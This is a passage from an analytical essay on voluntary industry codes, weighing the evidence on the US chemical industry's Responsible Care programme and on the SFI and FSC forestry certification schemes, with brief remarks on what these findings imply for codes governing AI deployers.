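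Informal methods have limits too. Shaming fails if members can hide their performance from each other, which is easy when they grade themselves. Sharing know-how works best for changes that also save the firm money, and the firm might have made some of those changes without a code. The effect of norms is harder to assess, because managers who have only learned to talk about a new norm can sound much like those who have absorbed it.

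### Codes as clubs

Potoski and Prakash combine several of these ideas in a theory that compares voluntary environmental programmes to clubs, which can keep non-members out. A better reputation for the whole industry benefits every firm, including those that did nothing. But only members can use a programme's brand, and they can all use it at once, so the brand gives firms a reason to join that the industry's shared reputation does not.

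In return for using the brand, members mainly have to follow the rules, so the sponsor has to decide how strict to make them. Strict rules make the brand more valuable but keep many firms out. Lax rules attract more members, which helps up to a point because more people come to recognise the brand. But if every firm joins, the brand no longer shows which ones are leaders. A sponsor can avoid this by offering several levels, as the LEED scheme for green buildings does with its silver, gold and platinum ratings.

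Rules alone don't protect the brand from members who ignore them. Potoski and Prakash say that a club also needs "swords", meaning outside audits, disclosure of information and sanctions. A sponsor could also earn a good name with strict rules and then quietly relax them, and Potoski and Prakash think people may be particularly likely to suspect industry associations of this. Even an honest club can fail if customers don't care enough to reward its members.

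Van 't Veld and Kotchen (2010), in a paper also called *Green Clubs*, turn the theory into a mathematical model. Firms in the model can make a product cleanly, but buyers can't see whether they have, so without a club no firm would bother. A club with n members sets a standard θ for how clean production must be. The total benefit to society is

W = n[f(θ) − αθ − c(n)] + Nβg(nθ)

Here f(θ) is the value of a cleaner product to its buyer, αθ is the extra cost of making it, and c(n) is each member's share of the club's running costs. The last term is the value of a cleaner environment to all N consumers, whether or not they buy from the club, and β measures how much that benefit matters.

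An industry association looks after its members, so it would stop tightening the standard once buyers would no longer cover the extra cost, even if other people would benefit from a stricter one. Van 't Veld and Kotchen conclude that a government that can't control a club's size may prefer to leave the club to industry when the public benefits are small, and to environmental groups when they are large.

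An industry code for AI could protect buyers much better than it protects everyone else. A job applicant wrongly rejected by an employer's AI tool is not the employer's customer and cannot pay for a fairer tool, so a code that depends on rewards from customers would probably do little to help.

Some evidence supports club theory. Prakash and Potoski found that members of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, on average pollute less and comply better with government rules than non-members. But the standard comes from an independent standards organisation, and firms usually get their certificates from outside auditors. The finding is encouraging for codes with similar checks, but it is weak evidence about codes that firms only have to sign.

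### Heading off a law

Firms may also write a code to avoid a costlier law. Suppose a new law would cost each firm 150 a year, and a code that costs each firm 100 a year would persuade lawmakers to drop it. Each firm is better off with the code, even if the code has no effect on customers. Potoski and Prakash call this the pre-emption view. Codes can reduce demand for a law by convincing people that somebody is dealing with the problem.

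A code can head off a law if lawmakers believe the code is working, whether or not it is. Barnett and King note that an association might prevent penalties by getting its members to improve, or by coordinating their lobbying and advertising. If following the code costs each firm 100, and a publicity campaign that works as well costs each firm 10, firms have little reason to follow the code. The free-rider problem also returns, because a firm escapes the law whether or not it followed the code.

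Adopting a code to pre-empt legislation can still lead to improvements if lawmakers are hard to convince. A legislature that asks for accident figures every year and has a bill ready gives firms a much stronger reason to comply than one that accepts their promotional material. The threat has to last, however, because firms lose this reason to comply once lawmakers lose interest.

Potoski and Prakash find the pre-emption view plausible but incomplete, because it doesn't explain why campaign groups that often criticize business have set up their own codes in forestry and fishing. They also argue that the founders' motives matter less than the results, because a code created to avoid regulation can become more serious over time.

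### What the evidence would have to show

King and Lenox drew two predictions about pollution from the dispute over whether codes need penalties. If shaming, norms and know-how are enough, firms that join a code without penalties should reduce pollution faster than firms that stay out. If opportunism outweighs those pressures, members should reduce it more slowly, because membership lets them look responsible while making less effort. Theories of signalling and pre-emption suggest other patterns.

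| If this is the main force | Who joins | What members do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunism, with no penalties | Poor performers looking for cover | Improve more slowly than non-members |
| Shaming, norms and know-how | Good and poor performers | Improve faster, especially the worst |
| Signalling | Firms that are already careful | Stay ahead of non-members but change little |
| Pre-emption | Firms with the most to lose from a law | Improve while the threat lasts, if lawmakers check |

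To tell whether firms join a code to improve or only to look better, researchers need to follow them from before they joined until some years afterwards. A membership list can't settle the question, because poor performers might join to hide, but King and Lenox point out that they also have the most to learn from other members. If members outperform non-members at a single point in time, that may only be because better firms were more likely to join.

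Even then, a comparison with non-members can miss a real effect. Members might train their suppliers, or customers might start to expect the same standards from every firm. If non-members improved as much as members, the code could seem to have no effect even though it had improved both groups. King and Lenox therefore also predicted that, if Responsible Care worked, the whole chemical industry would improve faster after it began.

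## Did Responsible Care make chemical plants cleaner or safer?

Responsible Care, the US chemical industry's environmental and safety code, probably did not make its members' plants cleaner than they would have been without it, and one careful study found that it made them dirtier. It may have prevented accidents, but the evidence for this is weak. Outside certification, which became compulsory in 2005, had no clear effect on either pollution or accidents. The industry did benefit, because an accident at one company did less damage to its rivals' share prices once the code existed.

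### A code written after Bhopal

In December 1984 a toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. Barnett and King put the number of deaths between 3,000 and 10,000, and some estimates are higher. The disaster soon affected other chemical companies. One insurance broker said that underwriters now had "an excuse to say no" to anything connected with chemicals, even operations that posed no danger to the public.

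The industry's reputation was already poor. According to polling by its trade association, which King and Lenox cite, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, except those who lived within a few miles of a plant.

The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, launched Responsible Care in 1988 and made it a condition of membership. Its roughly 180 members, which made most of the industry's output, had to adopt the programme or leave. It had six codes:

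- community awareness and emergency response
- pollution prevention
- process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and leaks
- employee health and safety
- distribution
- product stewardship, which covers suppliers and customers

Together the codes listed more than 100 management practices, which were process rules. For example, the pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by redesigning its production line or by using less paper in its offices.

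Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the report. The association told members to move at the pace that was right for them. In 1992 a campaign group, the Public Interest Research Group, tested the programme's openness by phoning 192 member plants with nine questions about their environmental and safety policies, which members were supposed to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58% responded and that 17% of those, or about 19 plants, answered every question.

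The association added reviews by industry peers in 1996, but these did not check whether plants obeyed the law. When the campaigners repeated their test in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the information.

### Why falling emissions don't settle the question

Chemical plants appear to have become cleaner in the 1990s, judging by the industry's own emissions reports. Since 1987, larger US factories have had to report their toxic chemical releases to a public government database, the Toxics Release Inventory. King and Lenox calculated from these reports that the chemical industry's emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half in about a decade.

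Plants in Responsible Care seem to have improved faster than other plants. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a working paper by the economists Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, reports that toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year between 1990 and 2000 at plants in the programme, compared with 2.6% a year at others.

Members' emissions cuts still don't show that Responsible Care reduced pollution beyond what would have happened without it. During the same decade, the Clean Air Act forced plants to install the best available controls for many hazardous air pollutants. If a member cut its emissions by 50 tonnes and a legally required filter accounted for 45 of them, the code could account for at most 5.

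Members also started out dirtier than non-members. A plant that has never looked for leaks can make big, cheap cuts in emissions in the first year it looks, while a clean plant has few left to make. King and Lenox found that poor performers tended to improve faster the following year, whether or not they were members. Some of that improvement is luck, because a plant with an accidental spill one year will usually look better the next. A fair test has to compare members with non-members that were about as dirty at the start.

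### Members did not improve faster

King and Lenox tried to make that comparison with data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much pollution to expect from a plant of a given size and line of business, and scored each plant by how far its pollution was above or below that level.

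In 1990, members polluted more than expected for their size and business, and they tended to be in dirtier lines of business. They were also larger and better known, which King and Lenox measured by asking business students which company names and brands they recognised. This looks like adverse selection, although many of these companies already belonged to the association when it adopted the code, so they hadn't chosen the code. The companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 are better evidence, and they were also dirtier than companies that stayed out, although the difference was smaller.

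King and Lenox used two statistical models to find out what members did next. The first compared members with non-members that were similar in size, initial pollution, line of business and how well known they were. Members improved more slowly, and the gap was statistically significant but modest, at about a ninth of the typical variation in companies' yearly improvement.

The weakness of this model is that members may differ from non-members in ways nobody measured. For instance, if members had older equipment that was expensive to clean up, they would have improved slowly with or without the code.

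The second model deals with this by comparing each company with itself. Old equipment that a company keeps throughout the period affects its years inside and outside the programme equally, so the effect cancels out. But a company that was a member every year has no outside years to compare, so the estimated effect of joining depends on the relatively few companies that joined or left between 1990 and 1996. Members again seemed to improve more slowly, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

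King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the programme began. From 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rate rose by only about 2. This difference was statistically significant even when they compared each company with itself. This comparison is stronger evidence than either of the other results, although it uses only three years of pre-programme data.

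King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have turned public attention towards companies outside it, which then cleaned up. If so, the code improved the industry without improving the companies that joined it. But stricter laws and newly public emissions data could have had the same effect on non-members, and the study can't separate these causes.

King and Lenox advise caution about claiming that the programme slowed members' progress, but they are more confident that it did not speed it up. They also note that members may have reported their emissions more fully than other companies, which would have made members look dirtier at the start.

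### Did joining make plants dirtier?

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger thought King and Lenox's evidence left the matter open. They worried that few companies had changed status, and that the output data King and Lenox used to estimate the size of plants in earlier years might contain errors. A plant whose production fell by 20% should have reported a ratio of 0.8, but it might have written 8 or 80.

They used *instrumental variables* to account for hidden differences. An instrument is something that makes companies more likely to join but has no other effect on their pollution. Suppose the association had waived its fee for companies picked at random, and 60% of them joined, compared with 40% of the rest. If pollution was then 2% higher on average in the group with the waiver, the higher rate of joining must be the cause, because the two groups were otherwise alike. The waiver led only an extra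 20% of the companies to join, so joining must have raised their pollution by about 10% (2 divided by 0.2).

Companies were not randomly assigned to Responsible Care, so Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for natural substitutes for random assignment, called instruments. One set of instruments describes a company's other plants. For example, if Dow Chemical faces pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey, the whole company has more reason to join the programme. Dow's plant in Louisiana then becomes a member plant for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. The other set includes whether the company belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed and how common membership was in its part of the industry.

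*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. It concludes that Responsible Care membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average, compared with statistically equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so membership set a plant back three to four years.

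This could be moral hazard, with companies putting off improvements such as a new scrubber once they had joined Responsible Care. But the study measured pollution, not managers' motives, so it can't show that they were thinking this way.

The result also assumes that the instruments affect pollution only through participation in the programme. Dow might use what it learned in New Jersey to clean up its plants in Louisiana too. This would make the programme look better than it was, so the true increase in pollution would be larger. But Dow might instead respond to pressure in New Jersey by moving its dirtiest production to Louisiana, and the result would wrongly attribute that pollution to the programme. Companies that joined a trade association in the early 1980s may also have been less interested in cutting pollution all along.

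In their working paper, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tested whether their instruments contradicted one another and found no sign that they did. That is reassuring, but the test can miss a flaw that all the instruments share. The working paper covered fewer plants and found no clear average effect in its main models, so the 15.9% figure is sensitive to the data and methods. Still, the programme seems unlikely to have reduced pollution enough to justify its claims, because neither version of the paper found such a reduction and King and Lenox didn't either.

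### Fewer accidents, perhaps

After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a US national commission recommended that oil and gas companies set up a self-regulation programme modelled on Responsible Care. At the time nobody had tested whether Responsible Care reduced accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran tested this in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, using data on 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. They counted 304 accidents that employers had to report because at least one person died or at least three went to hospital.

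They estimated that the programme prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a reduction of about 69%. It seemed to reduce fires, explosions, leaks and accidents linked to breaches of its codes by even more. They found no clear effect on fatal accidents.

The table shows how this estimate compares with the accidents that happened.

| | Accidents per 100 plants a year |
|---|---|
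| Non-member plants, actual | 1.12 |
| Member plants, actual | 1.59 |
| Member plants, estimated with the programme | 1.32 |
| Member plants, estimated without the programme | 4.31 |

Member plants had more accidents than other plants. The large estimated benefit depends entirely on the last row, the model's estimate of what would have happened without the programme. For that estimate to be right, member plants would have to have been nearly four times as accident-prone as the average non-member plant without the programme. Members did tend to have larger plants and more hazardous processes, so some extra risk is plausible, but a fourfold difference is large to accept on a model's estimate alone.

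The estimate is also imprecise. If the programme had no effect, chance would produce a result this strong between 5% and 10% of the time. Researchers usually want that figure below 5%.

A simpler method, matching, gave a much smaller estimate. It pairs each member plant with non-member plants that look similar in the data and compares their accidents. By this estimate, the programme prevented 0.66 accidents a year per 100 plants, about 29% of those members would otherwise have had. The prevented accidents are worth about $800 million a year by the first estimate and $180 million by matching. Matching can't adjust for differences missing from the data, such as how seriously a plant's manager takes safety, so the smaller figure isn't necessarily closer to the truth.

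The larger figure relies on a single instrument, the share of a company's toxic emissions that the law classes as hazardous air pollutants. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran reason that a company with a high share has to install expensive controls anyway. It can therefore keep the programme's promise to cut pollution at little extra cost, they argue, which gives it more reason to join for the publicity.

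They also argue that the share has no direct effect on accidents. Burning off fumes before they leave a chimney is a different job from putting guards on machines or monitoring pressure, and different government agencies oversee the two. Their model also accounted for past safety inspections, which could matter if inspectors went easier on members. *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* examines whether they did.

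This defence is reasonable but incomplete. Some hazardous air pollutants are also flammable or poisonous in large doses, so a company that handles a lot of them may have more accidents, or it may employ better safety engineers because it knows the danger.

The other half of the argument, the link between hazardous pollutants and joining, has a more serious problem. Li and colleagues expected the opposite link, because companies already paying to control these pollutants would not want the extra cost of a voluntary programme. An appendix to a later paper, *The Effects of Third Party Certification on Voluntary Self-Regulation of Accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2017), reports results from a similar model using data from 1995 to 2010. For the first ten years, companies with a high share of hazardous pollutants were, if anything, less likely to be members. Over the whole period there was no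 clear link, and the programme had no clear effect on accidents.

The two data sets overlap only partly, so the newer result doesn't disprove the older one. Responsible Care may have prevented accidents in its early years, when memories of Bhopal were fresh, and other companies may have caught up later. But if an instrument's link to joining can change direction from one data set to another, it is a weak basis for a claim as large as 69%.

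### Why safety might improve when pollution doesn't

If both of the 2013 results are right, Responsible Care made member plants safer but more polluting. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the difference to what each improvement costs a company and what the company gains from it.

Accidents are expensive for companies. By one figure, property damage alone averages $26 million, before legal claims and higher insurance premiums. Prevention can be fairly cheap, because much of it consists of managers paying attention and correcting mistakes they find. Workers also have their own reason to cooperate, because they don't want to get hurt.

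Cutting pollution often means redesigning a production process or buying new equipment. Most of the benefit goes to people outside the company, and the law did not limit some of the chemicals in the emissions database. A company that spends $5 million to cut those emissions may get very little of it back.

Responsible Care's methods were better suited to making plants safer than to making them cleaner, which cost more. A chief executive who has to sign a safety report and then face other chief executives at a regional meeting has a reason to question the plant managers. Their answers might reveal a faulty valve, but the company would still have to pay for a new production line.

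Accidents are also easier for outsiders to notice. An explosion makes the evening news, while a slow release of solvent vapour appears in a government database a year or more later. The chemical industry wrote Responsible Care to repair its reputation after a disaster, so it had good reason to work hardest on preventing another one.

This suggests that a code for AI deployers is most likely to reduce mistakes that cost the deployer money or embarrass it. A hospital, for example, has more reason of its own to catch an AI tool that misses strokes than one that gives some patients later appointments without anyone noticing.

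One of the two results may also be wrong. The studies used different instruments, and the accident estimate is less reliable. I would not rely much on the contrast until someone has tested accidents and pollution with the same method.

### What outside certification added

By 2002 the association had accepted that the programme had lost credibility. US law now imposed many of the same requirements, and some companies had begun to distance themselves from the programme. That June the association approved compulsory certification by outside auditors, to start in 2005. Every member had to pass its first audit by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years.

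Researchers could now test whether adding an outside check to an existing code improves results. The two main studies use *difference-in-differences*, which here means comparing the change among members after 2005 with the change among non-members over the same years. If yearly emissions fell by 20 tonnes at the average member plant and by 18 tonnes at the average non-member plant, the estimated effect of certification would be a reduction of 2 tonnes a year. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without certification.

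Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They found no statistically discernible average effect of certification on emissions, and this result held across several models. The published study doesn't support the fall in emissions reported in an early draft, which Li and colleagues cited in 2014 as a sign that certification could work.

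*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents.

The accident result is very uncertain because serious accidents are rare. The sample in the 2014 working paper by Li and colleagues had only 55 accidents at member plants in 16 years, and none in 2004 or 2009. The main estimate of certification's effect was close to zero, but the margin of error ran from about 0.4 fewer accidents a year per 100 plants to about 0.6 more. Member plants had about 0.8 accidents a year per 100 plants, so certification could have halved the number of accidents without the study detecting it.

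Timing could also hide an effect. Companies knew from 2002 that auditors were coming, and some may have made improvements before 2005. Others did not have to pass an audit until 2007, yet the accident study counts all members as certified from 2005.

Certification may also have worked by driving careless companies out of the association. If a company left to avoid an audit, the badge became more trustworthy even though no plant changed. Li and colleagues could not measure this in their working paper, because they dropped companies that had left by 2005 from the later years of their data. They also had to guess who was a member between 2002 and 2004 because, they say, the association refused to give them the membership records despite repeated calls and emails.

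Even so, it is surprising that neither study found a clear benefit, since companies that adopt ISO 14001, which also uses outside auditors, seem to pollute less. Responsible Care members could choose a certificate that combined the two. One difference is that companies choose to adopt ISO 14001, while the association required existing members to get certified. Another is that the law already required much of what the auditors checked.

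The auditors also checked management practices and set no limit on emissions, so a plant could have a well-run system for reviewing its pollution every year and still pollute heavily. The Joint Commission's AI certification for hospitals has the same limitation.

### What happened to rivals' share prices

The programme seems to have done better at its other purpose, improving the industry's reputation. Barnett and King studied 92 accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000 that each injured or killed someone. They left out Bhopal because it was so extreme. For each accident, they compared how the share prices of other companies with chemical operations moved over the next five days with how they would normally have moved.

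Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3% of their share price. The loss rose to about 1.1% between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and was negligible after the programme began.

Many things changed around 1990, so the timing alone is weak evidence. Barnett and King tested whether investors had gradually stopped thinking about Bhopal and found no sign of it. They also found that, before the programme, an accident at an association member harmed rivals more than an accident at another company did, and that this difference disappeared once the programme existed. This makes it more likely that the programme was responsible, although the association's lobbying or some other activity could have had the same effect.

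Barnett and King think the explanation is information. Members gave thousands of plant tours, and the association improved the emergency centre that tells firefighters what chemicals they are dealing with. A city manager who had toured an Exxon plant said he no longer had his earlier fears. He still expected accidents, but the company's openness mattered to him. The association also spent millions on advertising, and we can't tell from share prices whether investors were better informed or just less worried.

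An industry can therefore repair its reputation without cutting its pollution any faster. If the programme did prevent accidents, members earned part of that reputation. But a calmer stock market is poor evidence that a code has changed what its members do, because share prices would look much the same if plants were no safer and companies had only become better at explaining themselves.

The programme also gave companies little reason to try harder. Barnett and King found that when a rival had an accident, members' share prices were no better protected than those of non-members. A company could stay out of the programme, skip the codes and the yearly report, and benefit just as much from investors' calmer reaction to accidents.

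## What happened when foresters wrote their own code beside an outside one?

Competition with an outside code probably helped make the US forest industry's own code much stricter. By 2002 the industry had given up sole control of its rules, and independent auditors had certified most of the land in the programme. It is much less clear whether logging improved, because few studies have tested the code well. The best comparison of the two kinds of code comes from Chile, where an industry-backed scheme protected natural forest less well than the outside one.

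### Two codes for the same forests

In the early 1990s, US forest companies had an image problem much like the chemical industry's. Nash writes in *Industry Codes of Practice* that about 55% of respondents to polls commissioned by the largest companies thought the industry did not practise sustainable forestry. In 1990 the federal government had listed the northern spotted owl as threatened, which ended logging on about 9 million acres of the Pacific Northwest. The industry's trade association, the American Forest & Paper Association, decided publicity alone would not be enough, and in October 1994 its board approved the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI).

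The foresters' code already had a rival in the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which WWF, Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth had helped to launch in 1993 after governments at the Rio Earth Summit failed to agree on a treaty against tropical deforestation. *Codes of Conduct and Standard Setting in the Forest Sector* (Overdevest, 2004) describes how FSC's members vote in three equally weighted chambers (economic, social and environmental). Timber companies and retailers therefore can't outvote everyone else. To earn the FSC label, a forest owner has to meet 10 principles and 56 criteria, covering matters such as pesticides, workers' rights and indigenous peoples' use of the forest. Independent certifiers inspect the forest before issuing a five-year certificate, and return every year.

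SFI's members promised to replant promptly, protect streams and limit the size of clearcuts, areas where loggers fell all the trees. But each company decided how to do this and reported its own results to the association once a year. A reader's letter in BuildingGreen, *AF&PA Not Doing Enough*, objected that members would face no "external review or oversight of any sort". The association did have a panel of outside experts. But Sampson's sympathetic account, *The Sustainable Forestry Initiative Program*, explains that the panel at first concentrated on how staff analysed the companies' figures, and only later asked whether the figures were true.

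Members also bought most of their wood from other people, with their own land supplying 29% of the total in 1998, according to the American Forest & Paper Association's *Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) Program* (1999). For the rest, they could train loggers and send advice to landowners, but they had no right to manage the land. A hospital that buys an AI tool has similarly limited control over its vendor.

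### How the industry's code changed

Sampson reports that market research showed people trusted SFI less because the association ran it. In 1998 the association introduced voluntary verification, although a company could still verify itself. In 2001 it handed the rules to a separate board, which became legally independent in January 2002.

| | FSC, about 2003 | SFI in 1996 | SFI in 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
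| Who controls the rules | Economic, social and environmental chambers with equal votes | The trade association | A board with equal shares for industry, conservation groups, and academics or other professionals |
| What the rules look like | 10 principles, 56 criteria | General principles and guidelines | 34 performance measures, 118 mandatory indicators |
| Who checks | Independent certifiers | Each company reports on itself | Independent auditors, if the company seeks certification |

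Certification remained optional but spread quickly. The Sustainable Forestry Initiative reported that the area certified to its standard grew from 700,000 acres at the end of 1998 to 154 million acres ten years later. Companies that used an independent auditor also had to publish a summary of the findings, and anyone could file a complaint. BuildingGreen's *Groups Challenge Timber Companies Under SFI Rules* reports that two environmental groups filed complaints in December 2006. One accused Weyerhaeuser of harming spotted owls in Washington, and the other wanted Plum Creek to lose its certificate for breaking forestry laws in Maine.

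Overdevest, who drew on 40 interviews in the US, concluded that codes from campaign groups had pressured rival schemes to raise their standards. Some buyers did treat the two labels differently. For example, BuildingGreen's *Sustainable Forest Industry* (2000) explains that its directory of green products accepted only FSC-certified wood because FSC had stricter standards and checks. But SFI might have tightened its rules anyway. The chemical industry also brought in outside auditors a few years later, without a campaigners' code competing for its members.

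FSC had a different weakness. Overdevest found that it struggled to build up enough certified wood to supply a market. FSC has since allowed companies to mix certified wood with certain kinds of uncertified wood. This makes labelled products easier to supply, but buyers can no longer assume that all the wood in them came from a certified forest. It is unclear how much competition from SFI influenced the change.

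The two schemes now look more alike from the outside. SFI's board has environmental, economic and social chambers too, according to Wikipedia's *Sustainable Forestry Initiative*. Yet the Fibre Box Association's *Sustainable Forestry and Certification Programs in the United States* (2023), a paper from a packaging industry body, lists clearcutting, chemicals and plantations among the subjects on which the two standards still differ. These are some of the rules that cost a timber company most. SFI may have moved furthest on what buyers check first, such as who sits on the board.

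### Did expulsions keep bad companies out?

The forest association expelled 15 member companies in 1996, the year it made SFI a condition of membership. Ten more resigned, citing SFI as a reason. The association suspended one member in 1997 and three in 1998, and terminated one membership in 1999. It had about 200 member companies and associations in 1999, so the 1996 expulsions removed a noticeable share of the membership.

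The association's published list gives no other reason for the expulsions. The association had no inspectors in 1996 to catch members logging badly, so most of these companies were probably expelled for refusing to sign up or failing to report. The press covered the departures, but BuildingGreen's *AF&PA Loses Members Over Sustainable Forestry* (1996) also reported criticism of SFI for having no independent certification.

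A company has less reason to join a code just for the badge if it expects to be expelled for ignoring it. Lenox and Nash looked for this pattern in 2003 by comparing SFI with Responsible Care and the codes of the chemical distributors' and textile makers' associations. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox 2003) summarises their results for more than 4,000 US firms. Dirtier firms were more likely to join at least one of the programmes, while cleaner firms were more likely to join another. The programmes that avoided attracting dirtier firms had a history of expelling members who didn't comply.

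Lenox does not name the programmes in this summary, but the one that attracted cleaner firms was probably run by either the forest association or the chemical distributors. Earlier research had found that dirtier firms joined Responsible Care, the chemical association's programme, and Nash reports that the association said it had expelled nobody. The forest association and the distributors had both expelled members. The distributors ended three memberships in 1995 and nine more after 1998, when companies refused to let outsiders check them.

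Lenox and Nash only speculate that expulsions explain the difference, and four programmes are too few to settle it. The codes also differed in cost, what they required and who was watching. Expelling the worst firms can make a membership list look cleaner without deterring anyone. Pollution is also an awkward measure for a forestry code, because a paper company can run a clean mill and still log carelessly.

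Even if the threat of expulsion works as Lenox and Nash suspect, it mainly affects which firms join, and careless firms that don't join can keep logging as before.

### What SFI did in the forest

The forest association's own figures show a large change in training and almost none in replanting. Trained loggers delivered 34% of members' wood in 1995 and 80% in 1997. Sampson puts the share at 94% a few years later. Where members replanted, they did so within two years of the harvest 97% of the time in both 1995 and 1998. The average clearcut stayed between 57 and 66 acres.

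Replanting had little room to improve, and companies may have changed their habits just before the period these figures cover. Trained loggers may also have done less damage to streams and soil, which the figures don't measure. Still, anyone judging the code by its training figures would have thought it was transforming the industry.

From 1999, two foresters, one from a conservation group and one from the US Forest Service, worked on a three-year project to check companies' reports against conditions on the land. They carried out over 50 field reviews, and the outside panel concluded that the reports were accurate. That conclusion makes the figures more believable, but it doesn't show what members would have done without SFI.

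Several independent studies are more favourable. *Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?* (Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter, 2015) reviews the research on forest certification up to that year. A 2005 study it describes found that US loggers followed recommended practices more often when they delivered to an SFI-certified mill. Another found that landowners with SFI or FSC certificates did more for biodiversity than those without. A 2012 survey of certified forest managers in the US and Canada concluded that both schemes had led to substantial changes.

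None of this work rules out a selection effect, and managers who paid for a certificate may overstate what it achieved. Blackman and colleagues found only six quantitative studies of forest certification that tried to account for selection, and none was about SFI.

One of the six studies covered both FSC and PEFC, an international certification system that industry sponsors. It compared forest owners in Sweden and found that neither certification reduced breaches of the rules protecting areas of high conservation value.

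### Three schemes in Chile

Chile is a more direct test, because forestry companies there made roughly the same promise under three schemes at about the same time. The companies had been clearing natural forest to plant pine and eucalyptus, and all three schemes prohibited this.

The main forestry trade association developed the first scheme, CERTFOR, with several quasi-governmental agencies but without environmental groups. FSC was the second. The third, the Joint Solutions Project, began with a campaign by the group ForestEthics, which placed advertisements in the *New York Times* in 2002 urging Americans to buy Chilean timber only if FSC had certified it. The retailer Home Depot then helped bring the two sides together, and in 2003 Chile's two largest forestry companies, Arauco and CMPC, agreed with ten environmental groups to stop clearing natural forest on their land.

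Heilmayr and Lambin (2016), in *Impacts of nonstate, market-driven governance on Chilean forests*, used land-use maps to measure how fast each property's natural forest became plantation. They matched properties in the schemes with similar properties outside them, then compared how the rate changed in each group from 1986–2001 to 2001–2011. This adds matching to the difference-in-differences method that researchers used to study Responsible Care's outside certification.

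| Properties in | Change in the yearly conversion rate, in percentage points | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| FSC only | −0.87 (margin of error 0.37) | Yes |
| Joint Solutions Project only | −0.51 (0.30) | Yes |
| CERTFOR only | No significant reduction | No |
| Any of the three schemes | −0.34 (0.29) | Only in some models |

On a property with 1,000 hectares of natural forest, the FSC result means almost 9 fewer hectares a year became plantation. Together, the schemes cut the conversion rate by between 2% and 23%. They saved about 3,800 hectares, while owners in the study converted 124,000 hectares over the whole 25 years. The true effect was probably somewhat larger, because the second period includes a few years before the schemes began.

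An early outside assessment found that CERTFOR did little to protect natural forests, but its final standard clearly limited their conversion, so a weak rule on clearing doesn't explain its poor result. Heilmayr and Lambin think competition from FSC may have led to the stricter standard. If so, competition improved the text of the industry's code but didn't bring its results up to FSC's.

But the companies chose their schemes, which could explain some of the gap. Properties with FSC certificates already had lower rates of clearing. The method can't remove differences that appeared around the same time, such as a new chief executive who both stopped the clearing and applied to FSC. Because they had only three schemes to compare, Heilmayr and Lambin also don't claim that involving environmental groups caused the better results.

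### FSC doesn't always work either

FSC certification had no detectable effect on deforestation in Mexico. Blackman and colleagues studied 3,010 forest properties there from 2001 to 2012, of which 64 held an FSC certificate at some point. They matched certified properties with similar uncertified ones and followed both groups over time. Certified properties appeared to lose slightly more forest, but the difference was well within the margin of error. Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2018) again found no evidence of an effect in the final version of the study.

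Certification may still have had an effect. The properties were losing only about 0.1% of their area a year, so there was little deforestation to prevent. The margin of error in the 2015 version includes a fall of roughly a quarter, about as large as the best case for the three Chilean schemes combined. FSC's rules also cover workers, local communities and wildlife, and satellite images of tree cover can't show the effects on those.

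Differences in who joined may explain much of the contrast between Mexico and Chile. FSC's early promoters in Mexico concentrated on forests that were already well managed. Certifiers later sent 35 Mexican properties more than 1,000 requests for corrections, most of them about minor procedural matters. In Chile, campaigners targeted companies because they were clearing a lot of forest. Before properties joined the three schemes, they were losing natural forest at 1.83% a year, more than twice the rate for central Chile.

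Results elsewhere vary. In the Indonesian part of Borneo, FSC certification reduced deforestation but left more small gaps in the forest. Two master's theses found no reduction in Peru or Cameroon. *Do forest concessions decrease deforestation* (Le Velly, 2019) describes the evidence on FSC as mixed and dependent on context. FSC's independence therefore doesn't guarantee results, but there is better evidence that FSC works than that the industry-backed schemes do.

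### When competition raises standards

Suppose a strict badge costs a timber company 50 a year, an easy one costs 20, and buyers will pay a total of 60 extra a year for certified wood. If all the buyers accept either badge, the company gains 40 with the easy badge and only 10 with the strict one, so it chooses the easy one. But if the buyers who pay two-thirds of that extra money insist on the strict badge, the easy one brings in only 20, which just covers its cost. The company then does better with the strict badge, which still gains it 10.

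The easy scheme has to improve or lose members. It might tighten its rules until its badge costs 35 and satisfies buyers who will pay 50 in total. The company then keeps 15, more than the 10 it would keep with the strict badge. Forests are better off than under the old easy badge, but the scheme has improved only as much as buyers required.

Those buyers are rarely the public. Overdevest points out that most people who buy lumber or printer paper don't know who produced it. Large retailers do know, and campaigners can embarrass them, which is why Home Depot mattered in Chile. Arauco and CMPC at first backed CERTFOR as an alternative to FSC, but they sought FSC certification as well after campaigners kept criticising CERTFOR.

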